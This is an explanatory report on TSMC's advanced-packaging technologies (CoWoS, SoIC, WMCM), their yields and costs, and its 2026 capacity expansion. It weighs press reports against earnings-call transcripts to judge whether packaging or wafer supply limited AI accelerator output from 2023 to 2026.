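# TSMC's Advanced-Packaging Expansion in 2026

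## How an AI accelerator is packaged

Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon into one working part, using much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board can carry. It is the last stage in making an AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, does most of this work with a process it calls CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, told a conference in August 2026 that the company had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years but still had not fully met demand, according to *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), a news report from the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce.

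### Front end and back end

Chipmaking has two stages, the front end and the back end. In the front end, a factory builds transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer, usually a disc 300 millimetres across, over hundreds of steps. In the back end, machines test the finished wafer, saw it into rectangular dies and mount each die in a package, which protects the silicon and spreads its tiny contacts out to a spacing that a circuit board can match. The back end is comparatively cheap for an ordinary chip, and many chip companies hand it to outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor.

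An AI accelerator blurs the division between front-end and back-end work because its package contains wiring that only wafer-fab tools can make. Much of the packaging therefore takes place in clean rooms and uses lithography, copper plating and polishing. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC still classifies stacking dies on top of one another as front-end work and CoWoS as back-end work, though it describes both as uses of wafer processes.

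### Why one die is not enough

A lithography scanner projects a pattern onto the wafer one field at a time, and the field has a maximum size. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, gives this maximum as 25.52 by 32.52 millimetres, or about 830 square millimetres. Engineers call this area the reticle size, and it limits how large a single die can be. Each of the two compute dies in Nvidia's B200 accelerator is already close to the limit, at roughly 800 square millimetres, according to *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, a cost estimate by the research group Epoch AI. To build a larger processor, designers have to connect multiple dies.

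The other reason is memory, which arrives as separate silicon because it needs a different manufacturing process from logic and is made by different companies. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies with an unusually wide connection to the processor. The current generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as HBM3. At 16 gigabits per second per connection, one stack can deliver about 4.1 terabytes per second, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, a conference review from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026).

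The thousands of parallel wires to each HBM stack work only over very short distances. Ahmad and colleagues describe a design from the chip company Marvell in which the standard connection between HBM and processor is 6.5 millimetres long. Longer wires would weaken the signals and raise the energy needed to send each bit. An ordinary package also could not fit so many wires. The joints between a die and the fine wiring of a CoWoS package are 30 to 60 micrometres apart. A square millimetre holds nearly 500 joints at a spacing of 45 micrometres, but only about 60 at 130 micrometres, a spacing that TSMC's engineers still considered difficult for joints to a package's base.

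CoWoS gets around this by putting an extra layer, the interposer, between the dies and the substrate, a board of resin and copper that links the package to the circuit board. The dies sit side by side on the interposer, whose fine wiring carries the traffic between them. Packaging engineers call this arrangement 2.5D. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee and colleagues), another TSMC paper from 2023, explains the term: the dies rest on a second level of silicon, but that level contains no working circuits of its own.

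### From blank wafer to finished package

In the original form of CoWoS, the interposer begins as a blank silicon wafer. The factory etches deep, narrow holes into it and fills them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. On top it builds several layers of copper wiring, and it sinks capacitors into trenches to steady the power supply. None of this needs the newest equipment. AnandTech's *3DFabric* notes that interposers often come from a 65-nanometre process or similar, a technology about two decades old. But an interposer larger than one reticle needs several neighbouring exposures, and the wires have to meet exactly at the seams, which is called stitching.

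The wafer is still too thick for the copper in the holes to reach the other side. Grinding down the back exposes the copper but leaves a thin sheet of silicon that bends and cracks easily. In an interview, former TSMC packaging executive Shin-Puu Jeng recalled a crisis over these thin interposers during the first project, for the programmable-chip maker Xilinx. At one point the yield was zero (Ho, 2026, *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*, DIGITIMES). TSMC nevertheless began volume production in 2012.

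The factory next attaches the dies, using only known good dies, meaning processors and memory stacks that have already passed their own tests. A machine sets each die face down on the interposer wafer with its microscopic solder bumps on the matching pads, and heat fuses the joints. This is the "chip on wafer" half of the name. A liquid resin, the underfill, then seeps into the gap beneath each die and hardens around the joints. A moulding compound fills the space between the dies, turning the assembly into a solid disc. Grinding thins and flattens the disc, and a saw cuts it into modules, each containing processors and memory. Larger interposers mean fewer modules per wafer, so packaging capacity in wafers per month is by itself a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

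The order of grinding and bumping varies. For silicon interposers, Amkor (2018) shows a flow that exposes the vias and puts copper pillars on the back before any die is attached. In the newer CoWoS-L flow of Hu and colleagues, the wiring and solder bumps go on the underside after the dies are attached and covered with moulding compound.

The "on substrate" half is a second round of soldering. Larger bumps attach the module to its substrate, more underfill protects the bumps, and a metal ring or lid stiffens the package. Packages then undergo a final electrical test, and only those that pass receive power-delivery parts and other components, according to Epoch AI's description of the B200 sequence.

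CoWoS is a "chip last" process, in which the factory finishes the interposer before attaching any dies. In a "chip first" process, such as the integrated fan-out (InFO) packaging that TSMC developed for phones, the factory places the dies first and builds the wiring over them. TSMC (2021) uses this distinction to separate its two packaging families. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for systems with several dies, treats chip-first as the simpler flow but favours chip-last, because wiring flaws ruin good dies if the dies are already in place. In a chip-last flow, the factory can discard a faulty interposer without losing any dies.

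### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in interposer material. The figures in the table come from TSMC's *CoWoS* product page and from papers and announcements by its engineers and executives.

| Version | What connects the dies | Finest wiring | Interposer size | Volume production since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon | Below 1 micrometre | Up to 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 mm² | 2012 |
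| CoWoS-R | Layers of polymer and copper | 2-micrometre lines and gaps | Recommended by TSMC above 3.3 reticles | 2023 |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges in a moulded layer | Below 1 micrometre in the bridges | 3.5 reticles at first, 5.5 in 2026 | 2024 |

CoWoS-S has the finest wiring across the whole interposer. CoWoS-R has less dense wiring, but its flexible layer reduces strain on the solder joints below. CoWoS-L combines the two materials, using silicon where dies exchange data and cheaper, coarser wiring everywhere else.

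To make a CoWoS-L interposer, the factory first grows copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, then places tested silicon bridges among them and fills the gaps with moulding compound. After polishing the surface flat, it adds a layer of wiring for the dies to sit on. The posts carry power and signals straight up from the substrate, and the bridges provide the dense wiring between neighbouring dies. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the design on an interposer of 43 by 58 millimetres, with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges.

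Large packages moved to this version because a single sheet of silicon is hard to make beyond about three reticles. TSMC had reached that size by stitching together the exposures of four masks. According to the same paper, going further would slow the scanners badly and make the seams harder to align. Fewer interposers would also fit on each wafer, and each would be more likely to have a defect. As a rough illustration, suppose that fatal flaws fall at random, averaging one per 10,000 square millimetres. A silicon interposer of 3,300 square millimetres would then have a 72 percent chance of being free of them, compared with 99.5 percent for a bridge of 50 square millimetres. Testing also catches a bad bridge before it is joined to anything expensive.

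TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that CoWoS-S had grown from 1.0 to 3.3 reticles over a decade and that development had shifted to CoWoS-L. Nvidia's B200 uses CoWoS-L. Epoch AI notes that packaging yields for the B200's generation, Blackwell, were low early in production but have since improved. By April 2026 TSMC was producing packages of 5.5 reticles, with about 4,600 square millimetres of interposer. It plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for around ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, and a larger one for 2029 (TSMC, 2026). Intel's competing process also uses silicon bridges, but embeds them in the substrate without an interposer.

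### SoIC and WMCM

CoWoS places dies side by side, while SoIC (system on integrated chips) stacks them and bonds them directly, copper to copper, without solder. This lets the joints sit much closer together, 6 micrometres apart in 2025 and 4.5 by 2029 on the schedule that He gave in August 2026. The number of joints in a given area rises with the square of the reduction in spacing, so going from 45 micrometres to 6 gives 56 times as many, consistent with He's claim of a more than fiftyfold gain in density. The bonding surfaces have to be extremely clean because silicon is rigid, and even a very small particle can hold two dies apart over a wide area around it. *CATCH* (2025), a cost-analysis tool for multi-die systems, models this failure separately from ordinary bad joints. SoIC complements CoWoS because a finished stack can go onto a CoWoS interposer like any other die. TSMC started volume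 production of SoIC with 3-nanometre dies in 2025.

WMCM, or wafer-level multi-chip module, is mainly for phones. It succeeds InFO, which has been used for several generations of iPhone processors and puts the memory in a separate package on top of the processor. WMCM places the processor, memory and other dies side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands WMCM Packaging for Apple* (2026) cites a January 2026 report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that Apple would adopt WMCM for the A20 chip of the iPhone 18. Investors' estimates in the same report put WMCM capacity at about 60,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. None of those wafers carries an AI accelerator, so including them in TSMC's advanced-packaging total overstates the capacity available for AI.

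### Warpage

Silicon expands much less when heated than the resin-based substrate beneath it. The two are soldered together at around 240 °C, and as the package cools, the substrate shrinks more than the silicon, which makes both bend. This mismatch grows with distance from the centre. If the substrate shrinks by ten parts per million more than the silicon for every degree, cooling by 200 °C leaves a mismatch of 80 micrometres at a point 40 millimetres out. That is more than half the distance between solder bumps spaced 130 micrometres apart. Joints near the edge can crack, touch their neighbours or fail to form.

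Hou and colleagues list warpage among the hardest problems of 2.5D packaging. The processors, memory stacks and incoming substrates each bend differently before assembly. In 2023 they expected mounting the module on its substrate to become the bottleneck at five to six reticles, where an interposer measures 75 to 85 millimetres along its longer side. They proposed spreading thick layers of wiring across the whole package area to act as a cushion and allow taller, more widely spaced joints. Test packages 91 millimetres square, without working circuits, bent by 65 micrometres at room temperature with a lid, and by up to 200 micrometres with only a stiffening ring. The engineers considered both results good for that size.

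*Review on warpage mechanisms and control of packaging substrates* (2025) groups the other ways manufacturers can control warpage into changes to process, material and structure. He said in August 2026 that buyers facing shortages were turning to several suppliers to get enough parts, and that differences in the parts' mechanical and thermal properties were making the process harder to control.

### What a bad join costs

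Once the underfill and moulding compound have hardened, manufacturers cannot remove a good die from a failed package and reuse it. One faulty connection can therefore scrap two processors and eight memory stacks that all worked before assembly.

A package also has many connections. *CATCH* calculates the yield of an assembly step as the yield of a single join raised to the power of the number of joins, multiplied by the yield of aligning one die raised to the power of the number of dies. For a package with 100,000 joins, ignoring alignment, about 90 percent of packages survive if one join in a million fails. Reaching 98 percent requires a failure rate of one in five million. Real packages tolerate somewhat more failures because many bumps carry power in parallel, so losing one may do no harm.

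Joining the dies to the interposer and joining the interposer to the substrate can each fail separately, so *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) multiplies the yields of the two steps to get the packaging yield. If each step has a 99 percent yield, the packaging yield is about 98 percent. The model also accounts for tests that pass some defective dies. If one in 500 "known good" parts is defective, about 2 percent of packages with ten parts will fail even when every join is sound.

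TSMC reports very high yields. Yuan Li-pen, a TSMC vice president, said in May 2026 that the yield of the 5.5-reticle CoWoS had passed 98 percent (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, Central News Agency, Taiwan). In August, another TSMC executive, He, reported yields of more than 98 percent across several customers' AI products and as much as 99 percent in some cases. These are a seller's figures for its own process, and the press reports do not specify which steps they include. However, two executives gave similar figures three months apart, and the figures are for products in volume production. Chang and Chao contrast TSMC's yield with the roughly 90 percent reported for Intel's competing process. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited by TrendForce, considers going from 90 to 98 percent far harder than reaching 90.

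The B200 gives a sense of the money involved. Epoch AI estimates that each one contains $2,900 of HBM and $900 of processor dies, so a failed package destroys $3,800 of working silicon. For every 1,000 good packages, the losses come out as follows:

| | 98% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started | 1,020 | 1,111 |
| Packages scrapped | 20 | 111 |
| HBM stacks lost | about 160 | about 890 |
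| Value of dies and memory lost | about $78,000 | about $422,000 |
| Loss per good package | $78 | $422 |

Raising the yield from 90 to 98 percent saves $344 per accelerator. It also lets a line ship about 9 percent more good packages from the same number of starts. Epoch AI's central estimate of the loss on a B200 is about $1,000, which is higher than the loss in either column and corresponds to a yield of roughly 79 percent. Epoch AI had no disclosed yield to work from, and its estimate ranges from $420 to $1,700.

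Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, doubted that TSMC had the problem under control. He wrote in August 2026 that CoWoS carried "yield risk, capacity constraints and high scrap costs", according to *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) in EE Times. Scrap costs can be high even at a 98 percent yield, because the contents of each package keep getting more valuable. Across the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, memory and processor dies made up 76 percent of spending on components in the last quarter of 2025 and packaging 15 percent, so each dollar of packaging work put at risk about five dollars of silicon from TSMC and other companies. At B200 prices, the 14-reticle package planned for 2028 would hold nearly $12,000 of dies and memory, three times as much as the B200, and would have about three times as many parts to join.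 If the risk per part were the same as in a ten-part package with a 98 percent yield, the yield on a thirty-part package would be 94 percent.

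## What TSMC said and what CNA reported in April 2026

On 16 April, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $35.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, 40.6 percent more than a year earlier, and a gross margin of 66.2 percent. On a call with analysts that day, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said the year's capital budget would be towards the high end of a range of $52 billion to $56 billion. TSMC had spent $101 billion over the previous three years. Huang did not say how much of the budget would go to packaging.

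The official transcript, TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), is the most reliable source for what the company said about packaging in April 2026. Neither Huang nor C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, mentioned packaging in his prepared remarks, and it came up only when analysts asked about it. Wei instead talked about making chips, including plans for three new 3-nanometre fabs, and about closing two old fabs.

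### Wei's answers on packaging

Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC planned its packaging capacity and how it worked with OSATs while expanding its own lines. Wei, who had already described chip fabrication capacity as very tight, replied that "our advanced packaging capacity is very tight also", so TSMC had to work with its OSAT partners. He added that TSMC was trying hard to increase its own packaging capacity. He did not say how large the shortfall was, name any partners or specify which steps they would take over.

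A supplier can gain from describing its product as scarce, since scarcity supports prices. But TSMC also had a reason to play down the shortage, because several analysts on the call were asking whether tight supply would drive customers to competitors. In September 2024, according to Taiwan News, the company was aiming to balance supply and demand for CoWoS by 2025 or 2026.

At the July 2026 results call, Wei again described packaging capacity as very tight and said TSMC was working to narrow the gap with demand, according to *台積電：先進封裝產能吃緊 樂見廠商投入新技術* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA).

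Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how TSMC would respond to customers considering EMIB, Intel's packaging process, and whether it was comfortable letting a competitor package compute dies that TSMC had made. Wei acknowledged that competitors had "very attractive technology" and said that more choice for customers could also mean more business for TSMC. He did not directly answer the question about compute dies. CNA reported that in July he welcomed other manufacturers' investment in new packaging technology because it gave customers more flexibility in their planning.

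Chan also asked which technology TSMC would use for larger packages. Wei said the main one was still large CoWoS, but that TSMC was building a pilot line for CoPoS, which uses square panels, and expected production "a couple of years later". Earlier that week, TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) had cited a Commercial Times report that the pilot line was expected to be finished in June, with production ramping up in 2028 or 2029. Wei confirmed the line and the rough timing of production, but not the June date.

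Chen also asked whether SoIC or CoPoS could solve the warpage of very large packages. Wei agreed that mechanical stress, warpage and heat were real challenges and said TSMC's experience made it confident it could solve them with its customers. When she asked whether TSMC would bring SoIC forward for this purpose, he said only that the pace would depend on customer demand.

### The closure of Fab 2 and Fab 5

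Wei's prepared remarks included one plan that the press has connected with packaging. TSMC would wind down Fab 2, which uses 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5, an 8-inch fab that focuses on gallium nitride, a material for power chips. It would then "use available space to optimize the support for leading-edge applications". Wei did not specify what the space would be used for, which could be packaging, testing or some part of wafer production.

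The closures were already known. TrendForce reported in August 2025 that TSMC had confirmed, after a board meeting, that it would end 6-inch production within two years and consolidate its 8-inch capacity. The same report cited the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, as saying that TSMC had told customers both fabs would stop production by the end of 2027. In his April remarks, Wei added an official but vague explanation of how the space would be used.

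The idea of using the space for packaging comes from press reports. In August 2025 the Commercial Times wrote that TSMC planned to move staff from its 8-inch fabs into advanced packaging. Another report, also relayed by TrendForce, suggested TSMC might convert some 8-inch sites to packaging or testing within 12 to 24 months. The reports are plausible because most of TSMC's 8-inch fabs are around Hsinchu, near Fab 20, one of its plants for 2-nanometre chips, so converting them would shorten the distance wafers travel to be packaged. On the April call, however, TSMC confirmed only the closures and their general purpose.

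### "Fully booked", 80 percent and tripling

Nobody on the call described packaging as "fully booked", so the phrase should not be presented as a quotation from Wei. It is stronger than "very tight" because it implies that customers have reserved all the capacity for some definite period. Three months later, 赵 wrote in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that CoWoS lines had been running full from 2024 to 2026 and that orders stretched into 2027. The article does not attribute this to TSMC. It may well be accurate, since Nvidia alone is taking more than half of TSMC's advanced-packaging output for 2026, according to an explainer from the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS News.

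Two numbers attributed to Wei are also missing from the transcript. Brown (2026) wrote in *TSMC's Q1 Call*, a same-day TVBS report, that Wei had "reiterated" that demand for CoWoS was growing by roughly 80 percent a year and had confirmed that TSMC was racing to triple capacity. The transcript is edited, so an omission is conceivable, but it does mark TSMC's correction to one of Wei's answers, about server processors.

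Brown's article also departs from the record elsewhere:

- Brown put TSMC's revenue forecast for the second quarter at more than 50 percent above the previous year. Huang gave 32 percent at the midpoint.
- Brown reported that Wei had raised the forecast for annual growth in AI accelerator revenue from 45 percent to between 54 and 56 percent. On the call, TSMC's head of investor relations confirmed that the existing forecast was already in the mid-to-high 50s, and Wei said growth was tending towards the higher 50s.
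- Brown included a target of 2026 for mass production of optical links built into chip packages, which nobody mentioned on the call.

Brown most likely combined the call with background material. The TVBS explainer, which seems to predate the call, also cites a TSMC figure of 80 percent annual demand growth.

The 80 percent figure has a firm source, but it refers to capacity. At a TSMC technology symposium in May 2026, vice president B.Z. Tien said the company expected its CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027, according to Focus Taiwan, CNA's English-language service. The Wallstreetcn article gives separate annual rates for 2022 to 2027, over 80 percent for CoWoS and over 90 percent for SoIC. Five years of growth at 80 percent would multiply capacity by about 19. Most of those years have passed, so we can't tell from the average how much capacity TSMC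 will add in 2027.

Tien's figure for demand was different. He expected demand for AI and high-performance computing chips to grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2027, TVBS News reported, or about 62 percent a year. Packaging capacity may need to grow faster than the number of chips as packages get larger. A growth rate for capacity does not measure growth in demand, because it leaves out the orders a manufacturer has to turn away when it is already selling everything it can make.

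The tripling may be another way of stating the 80 percent annual growth figure, since capacity growing at that rate would be 3.2 times as large after two years. But Brown did not give a starting point or a deadline, so readers cannot check the claim against anything TSMC has published.

### CNA's report on seven plants

The report that TSMC would equip seven plants in Taiwan for packaging is second-hand. It comes from Zuhair, in *TSMC Is Now Pushing to Solve One of the Biggest Constraints*, an article on the technology site Wccftech that summarises a CNA report. According to Zuhair, CNA reported that:

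- TSMC intended to equip seven fabs in Taiwan with advanced packaging, including CoWoS, WMCM and SoIC.
- It was looking to convert some older 8-inch fabs as well as develop new facilities.
- Its output would rise from 1.3 million wafers to as many as 2 million by 2027.
- It was also investing in two packaging facilities in Arizona, with mass production expected by 2030.

Zuhair did not name the seven plants, and it is unclear from the summary whether CNA's information came from TSMC, its suppliers or analysts. CNA's English-language report on the 16 April call (Focus Taiwan, 2026) led with the 3-nanometre expansion. Only one of the two fabs that Wei said would close, Fab 5, fits the description of an old 8-inch plant.

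Zuhair wrote that a large portion of the seven plants would serve AI, but gave no breakdown. Because the list of processes includes WMCM, some of the 2 million wafers would be for phones.

The summary also gives no unit of time for the wafer figures, which only make sense as annual totals. Two million wafers a year is about 167,000 a month, the same order of magnitude as the figure Chen (2026) reported from market talk in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. But Chen's figure is for CoWoS alone, while CNA's total apparently covers other processes too. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a factory that reaches 200,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year will produce far fewer than 2.4 million that year.

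CNA's figures are harder to reconcile with Tien's. An increase from 1.3 million to 2 million is 54 percent. Even if it all happened in one year, that is well below the growth of more than 80 percent that Tien gave for CoWoS and SoIC. Either the two figures cover different processes and periods, or CNA's source was more cautious than TSMC. Tien's figure deserves more weight because he is a named executive describing his company's plans.

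### TSMC's packaging sites in Taiwan

TSMC seldom confirms press reports about new sites. In January 2026 the Liberty Times, citing people in the company's supply chain, reported that TSMC would build four more packaging plants in Taiwan. TSMC declined to comment and said it would share information on new construction mainly through its public announcements, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

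CNA's June 2026 list of locations is a better guide than the second-hand count of seven. TSMC had packaging plants in Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung and Tainan and was building more in Chiayi, according to CNA's *台積電先進封裝廠5地開花 傳評估中科二林設廠未獲證實* (2026). That makes six areas, some with more than one plant. Counting Chiayi's first two plants separately would bring the total to seven, but Zuhair's summary doesn't indicate that CNA counted this way.

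The table combines CNA's list with other reports. AP7 and AP8 are the names of TSMC's packaging complexes in Chiayi and Tainan.

| Site | Process | Status in 2026 | Origin | Confirmed by TSMC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung | Varies by plant | Existing plants | Established sites | Yes, on its public list of fabs |
| Tainan, AP8 | CoWoS | Second plant planned as of January | First plant converted from an LCD factory | Purchase of the factory: yes. Second plant: no |
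| Chiayi phase one, AP7 | WMCM at first, then SoIC and CoWoS | Two plants, with production under way by July | New | Site: yes. Order of processes: no |
| Chiayi phase two | Not announced | Two or three more plants planned | New | Further plants: yes. Number announced in July: no |
| Hsinchu, Fab 2 and Fab 5 | Not announced | Chip production to end by the end of 2027 | Would be converted | Closure: yes. Use for packaging: no |
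| Erlin, in central Taiwan | Not announced | Rumoured in June | Would be new | No |

In August 2024 TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux for NT$17.14 billion ($537 million), according to Taiwan News. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (January 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that AP8, also in Tainan, would gain a second plant and that both plants would focus on CoWoS.

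Chiayi has the most official backing and the most contradictory reports. On 12 July 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, announced that TSMC would build more packaging plants in the second phase of the Chiayi Science Park. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reported that he said three, while AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) reported two. The counts may differ because TSMC had already started on a third Chiayi plant in June, according to the Wallstreetcn article, which would leave two of the three still to begin. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reported that TSMC did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the announcement. Wu's council oversees the science parks, so he is a good source on what the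 government has made room for, but TSMC decides when to build and what to install.

Reports also disagree about when Chiayi started. Wu said in July that the first phase was already in mass production, according to CNA's *嘉科二期台積電再設3座廠 打造全球先進封裝重鎮* (2026). In January, *Chiayi Plant To Be TSMC's Largest Packaging and Testing Facility*, by Chang and LaMattina, had given 2028 as the start of operations. The Wallstreetcn article gives June 2026 as the start of production but also says equipment is still being installed at both first-phase plants, with steady volume production expected in 2027. These dates probably mark different stages of one project, since a plant can ship its first products from one line while workers are still fitting out the rest. A plant "in production" may therefore be contributing only a small part of its eventual capacity.

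In September 2026 Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said the company was building 25 facilities worldwide, 13 of them in Taiwan, and still could not meet demand, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Hou's total includes wafer fabs as well as packaging plants, so it can't be used to check CNA's count of seven.

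## Whether packaging or wafers held back AI chips, 2023 to 2026

In April 2026 Wei called both chip fabrication and packaging very tight. Even when both are tight, one of them usually limits how many accelerators customers receive at any given time, and expanding the other doesn't increase supply. How much TSMC's packaging plants could raise the supply of AI chips therefore depends on which stage was the limit, and that changed between 2023 and 2026.

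### The smallest input sets the output

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM stacks, a slot on a packaging line, a substrate and time on a tester. None of these can replace another, so output equals the smallest number of accelerators that any one of them allows:

output = min(wafers, memory, packaging, substrates, testers)

In a hypothetical year, the industry has enough wafers for 500,000 accelerators, memory for 450,000, packaging for 400,000, and more than enough substrates and testers. It can finish 400,000 accelerators, leaving processor dies for another 100,000 and memory for another 50,000 in storage.

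| Change to the example | Accelerators finished | What now sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400,000 | Packaging |
| 25 percent more wafers | 400,000 | Packaging |
| 10 percent more packaging | 440,000 | Packaging |
| 25 percent more packaging | 450,000 | Memory |
| Packaging and memory both raised to 500,000 | 500,000 | All three equally |

More packaging helps only up to 450,000. A manufacturer that adds 100,000 packaging slots gets 50,000 more accelerators and 50,000 empty slots.

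Surpluses this large seldom last. A customer who knows it can package only 400,000 accelerators will not keep paying for 500,000 sets of dies, and TSMC, which runs both the wafer fabs and most of the packaging lines, plans the two with the same customers. If it plans well, both fill up together, so the fact that both are "very tight" is weak evidence of which has the smaller capacity.

Backlogs and idle machines are better evidence of which input is the limit. Finished dies pile up in front of the packaging lines if packaging is the limit, and packaging machines stand idle if wafers are. A statement that more of one input would let customers ship more products is also informative, because it is true only of the input in shortest supply.

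The formula doesn't account for designers having some freedom to change the mix of components, for example by putting fewer memory stacks beside each processor. It also leaves out production time. A leading-edge wafer spends several months in the fab, so the dies that reach a packaging line in July come from wafers started in the spring or earlier.

### Packaging ran short first, in 2023 and 2024

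Orders for accelerators jumped after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On TSMC's results call in July 2023, Wei said the company had no difficulty making the wafers that AI customers wanted but could not supply all the CoWoS packaging they needed. He planned to roughly double CoWoS capacity and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said at an industry event in Taipei that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. He said TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs and would take about a year and a half to catch up.

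Wei and Liu compared wafer production and packaging directly, so their statements are much stronger evidence than a remark that capacity is tight. Outside analysts agreed. SemiAnalysis named CoWoS and HBM as the constraints on AI chips in July 2023. In August 2024, Epoch AI reached a similar view of near-term production and saw more room in the supply of wafers. Packaging capacity took longer to catch up with demand than Liu expected, and by September 2024 TSMC was aiming to balance the two in 2025 or 2026.

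Packaging ran short before wafers largely because it was a small business with few other users. In July 2023 TSMC said AI server processors made up about 6 percent of its revenue. The rest of its advanced wafer capacity made chips for phones, computers and other products, and many of those markets were weak in 2023, which left room for AI orders. CoWoS had no similar spare capacity because few products other than large processors used it. For example, if accelerators take up 5 percent of one pool of capacity and 80 percent of another, and orders triple, the first pool has to grow by 10 percent, or not at all if it has enough slack, while the second has to grow by 160 percent.

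TSMC had also spent little on packaging. Huang told analysts in January 2026 that advanced packaging had once received at most 10 percent of the capital budget, and that it brought in about 8 percent of revenue in 2024 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

The large interposers in accelerators added to the strain on packaging. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, enough for 32 two-die processors before any losses to defects. An interposer of 3.5 reticles covers about 2,900 square millimetres, so only about 16 fit on a wafer. By this rough estimate, packaging one wafer of processors can take up to two wafers of CoWoS capacity. A modest increase in wafers for AI therefore greatly increased the work for the packaging lines.

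### Wafers became scarce by January 2026

Two years of growth in demand for AI chips used up the spare wafer capacity that phone makers had left. Accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, about three times the share in 2023, although the 2023 figure was based on a somewhat wider definition. Total revenue rose by about three-quarters over the same period, so revenue from AI processors grew roughly fivefold.

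Packaging rose from about 8 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10 percent in 2025. Total revenue grew by 35.9 percent in 2025, which implies that packaging revenue grew by about 70 percent or more. Some of that growth came from higher prices and from phone packaging, but it is consistent with the near-doubling of CoWoS capacity that He described.

On the January call, Wei mentioned a bottleneck in two answers, both to questions about electricity. Laura Chen asked whether data centres would have enough power for all the chips. Wei said cloud companies had told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He added that TSMC had checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no serious problem. Later, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked how many gigawatts of computing TSMC's forecast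 would support. Wei answered that the bottleneck was still "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption".

These remarks are good evidence that chips, not electricity, were holding back AI data centres, at least in the opinion of a chipmaker whose customers had strong reasons to ask for more. They are weaker evidence about packaging. A cloud company buys finished accelerators, so "silicon from TSMC" covers all of TSMC's work on them, including CoWoS. "Wafer supply" is more specific, but Wei was contrasting it with power, not with packaging.

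The remedies Wei listed more clearly suggest that he saw the problem in the front end, because all of them raise its output. TSMC was converting 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, moving work between different generations of equipment and trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. These were the only quick ways to raise front-end output, because a new fab takes two to three years to build. Wei said TSMC's capital spending for 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

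When Chen asked about packaging on the same call, Huang gave its share of revenue and spending and said that TSMC was investing where customers needed it. Neither he nor Wei said that packaging was in shorter supply than wafers. The evidence for January therefore modestly favors wafers as the main constraint.

### Three more 3-nanometre fabs in April

The evidence that wafers were holding back AI chips grew stronger in April. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan told Wei that all of TSMC's customers seemed to be saying wafers were still the biggest constraint, and suggested that a lack of clean-room space was slowing expansion. Wei did not dispute either point. He said TSMC was speeding up clean-room construction and tool purchases, and that he expected supply to remain very tight in 2027.

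Accelerator companies buy both wafers and packaging, so they are well placed to compare the two. However, Hariharan was summarising their public statements and did not name the companies. A company that wants a larger allocation of wafers also benefits from saying it lacks them.

TSMC's spending is harder to discount. The company does not normally add capacity to a generation of technology once it has reached the size originally planned. Wei announced an exception for 3 nanometres, with three additional fabs:

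- one in Tainan, with volume production from the first half of 2027
- one in Arizona, from the second half of 2027
- one in Japan, from 2028

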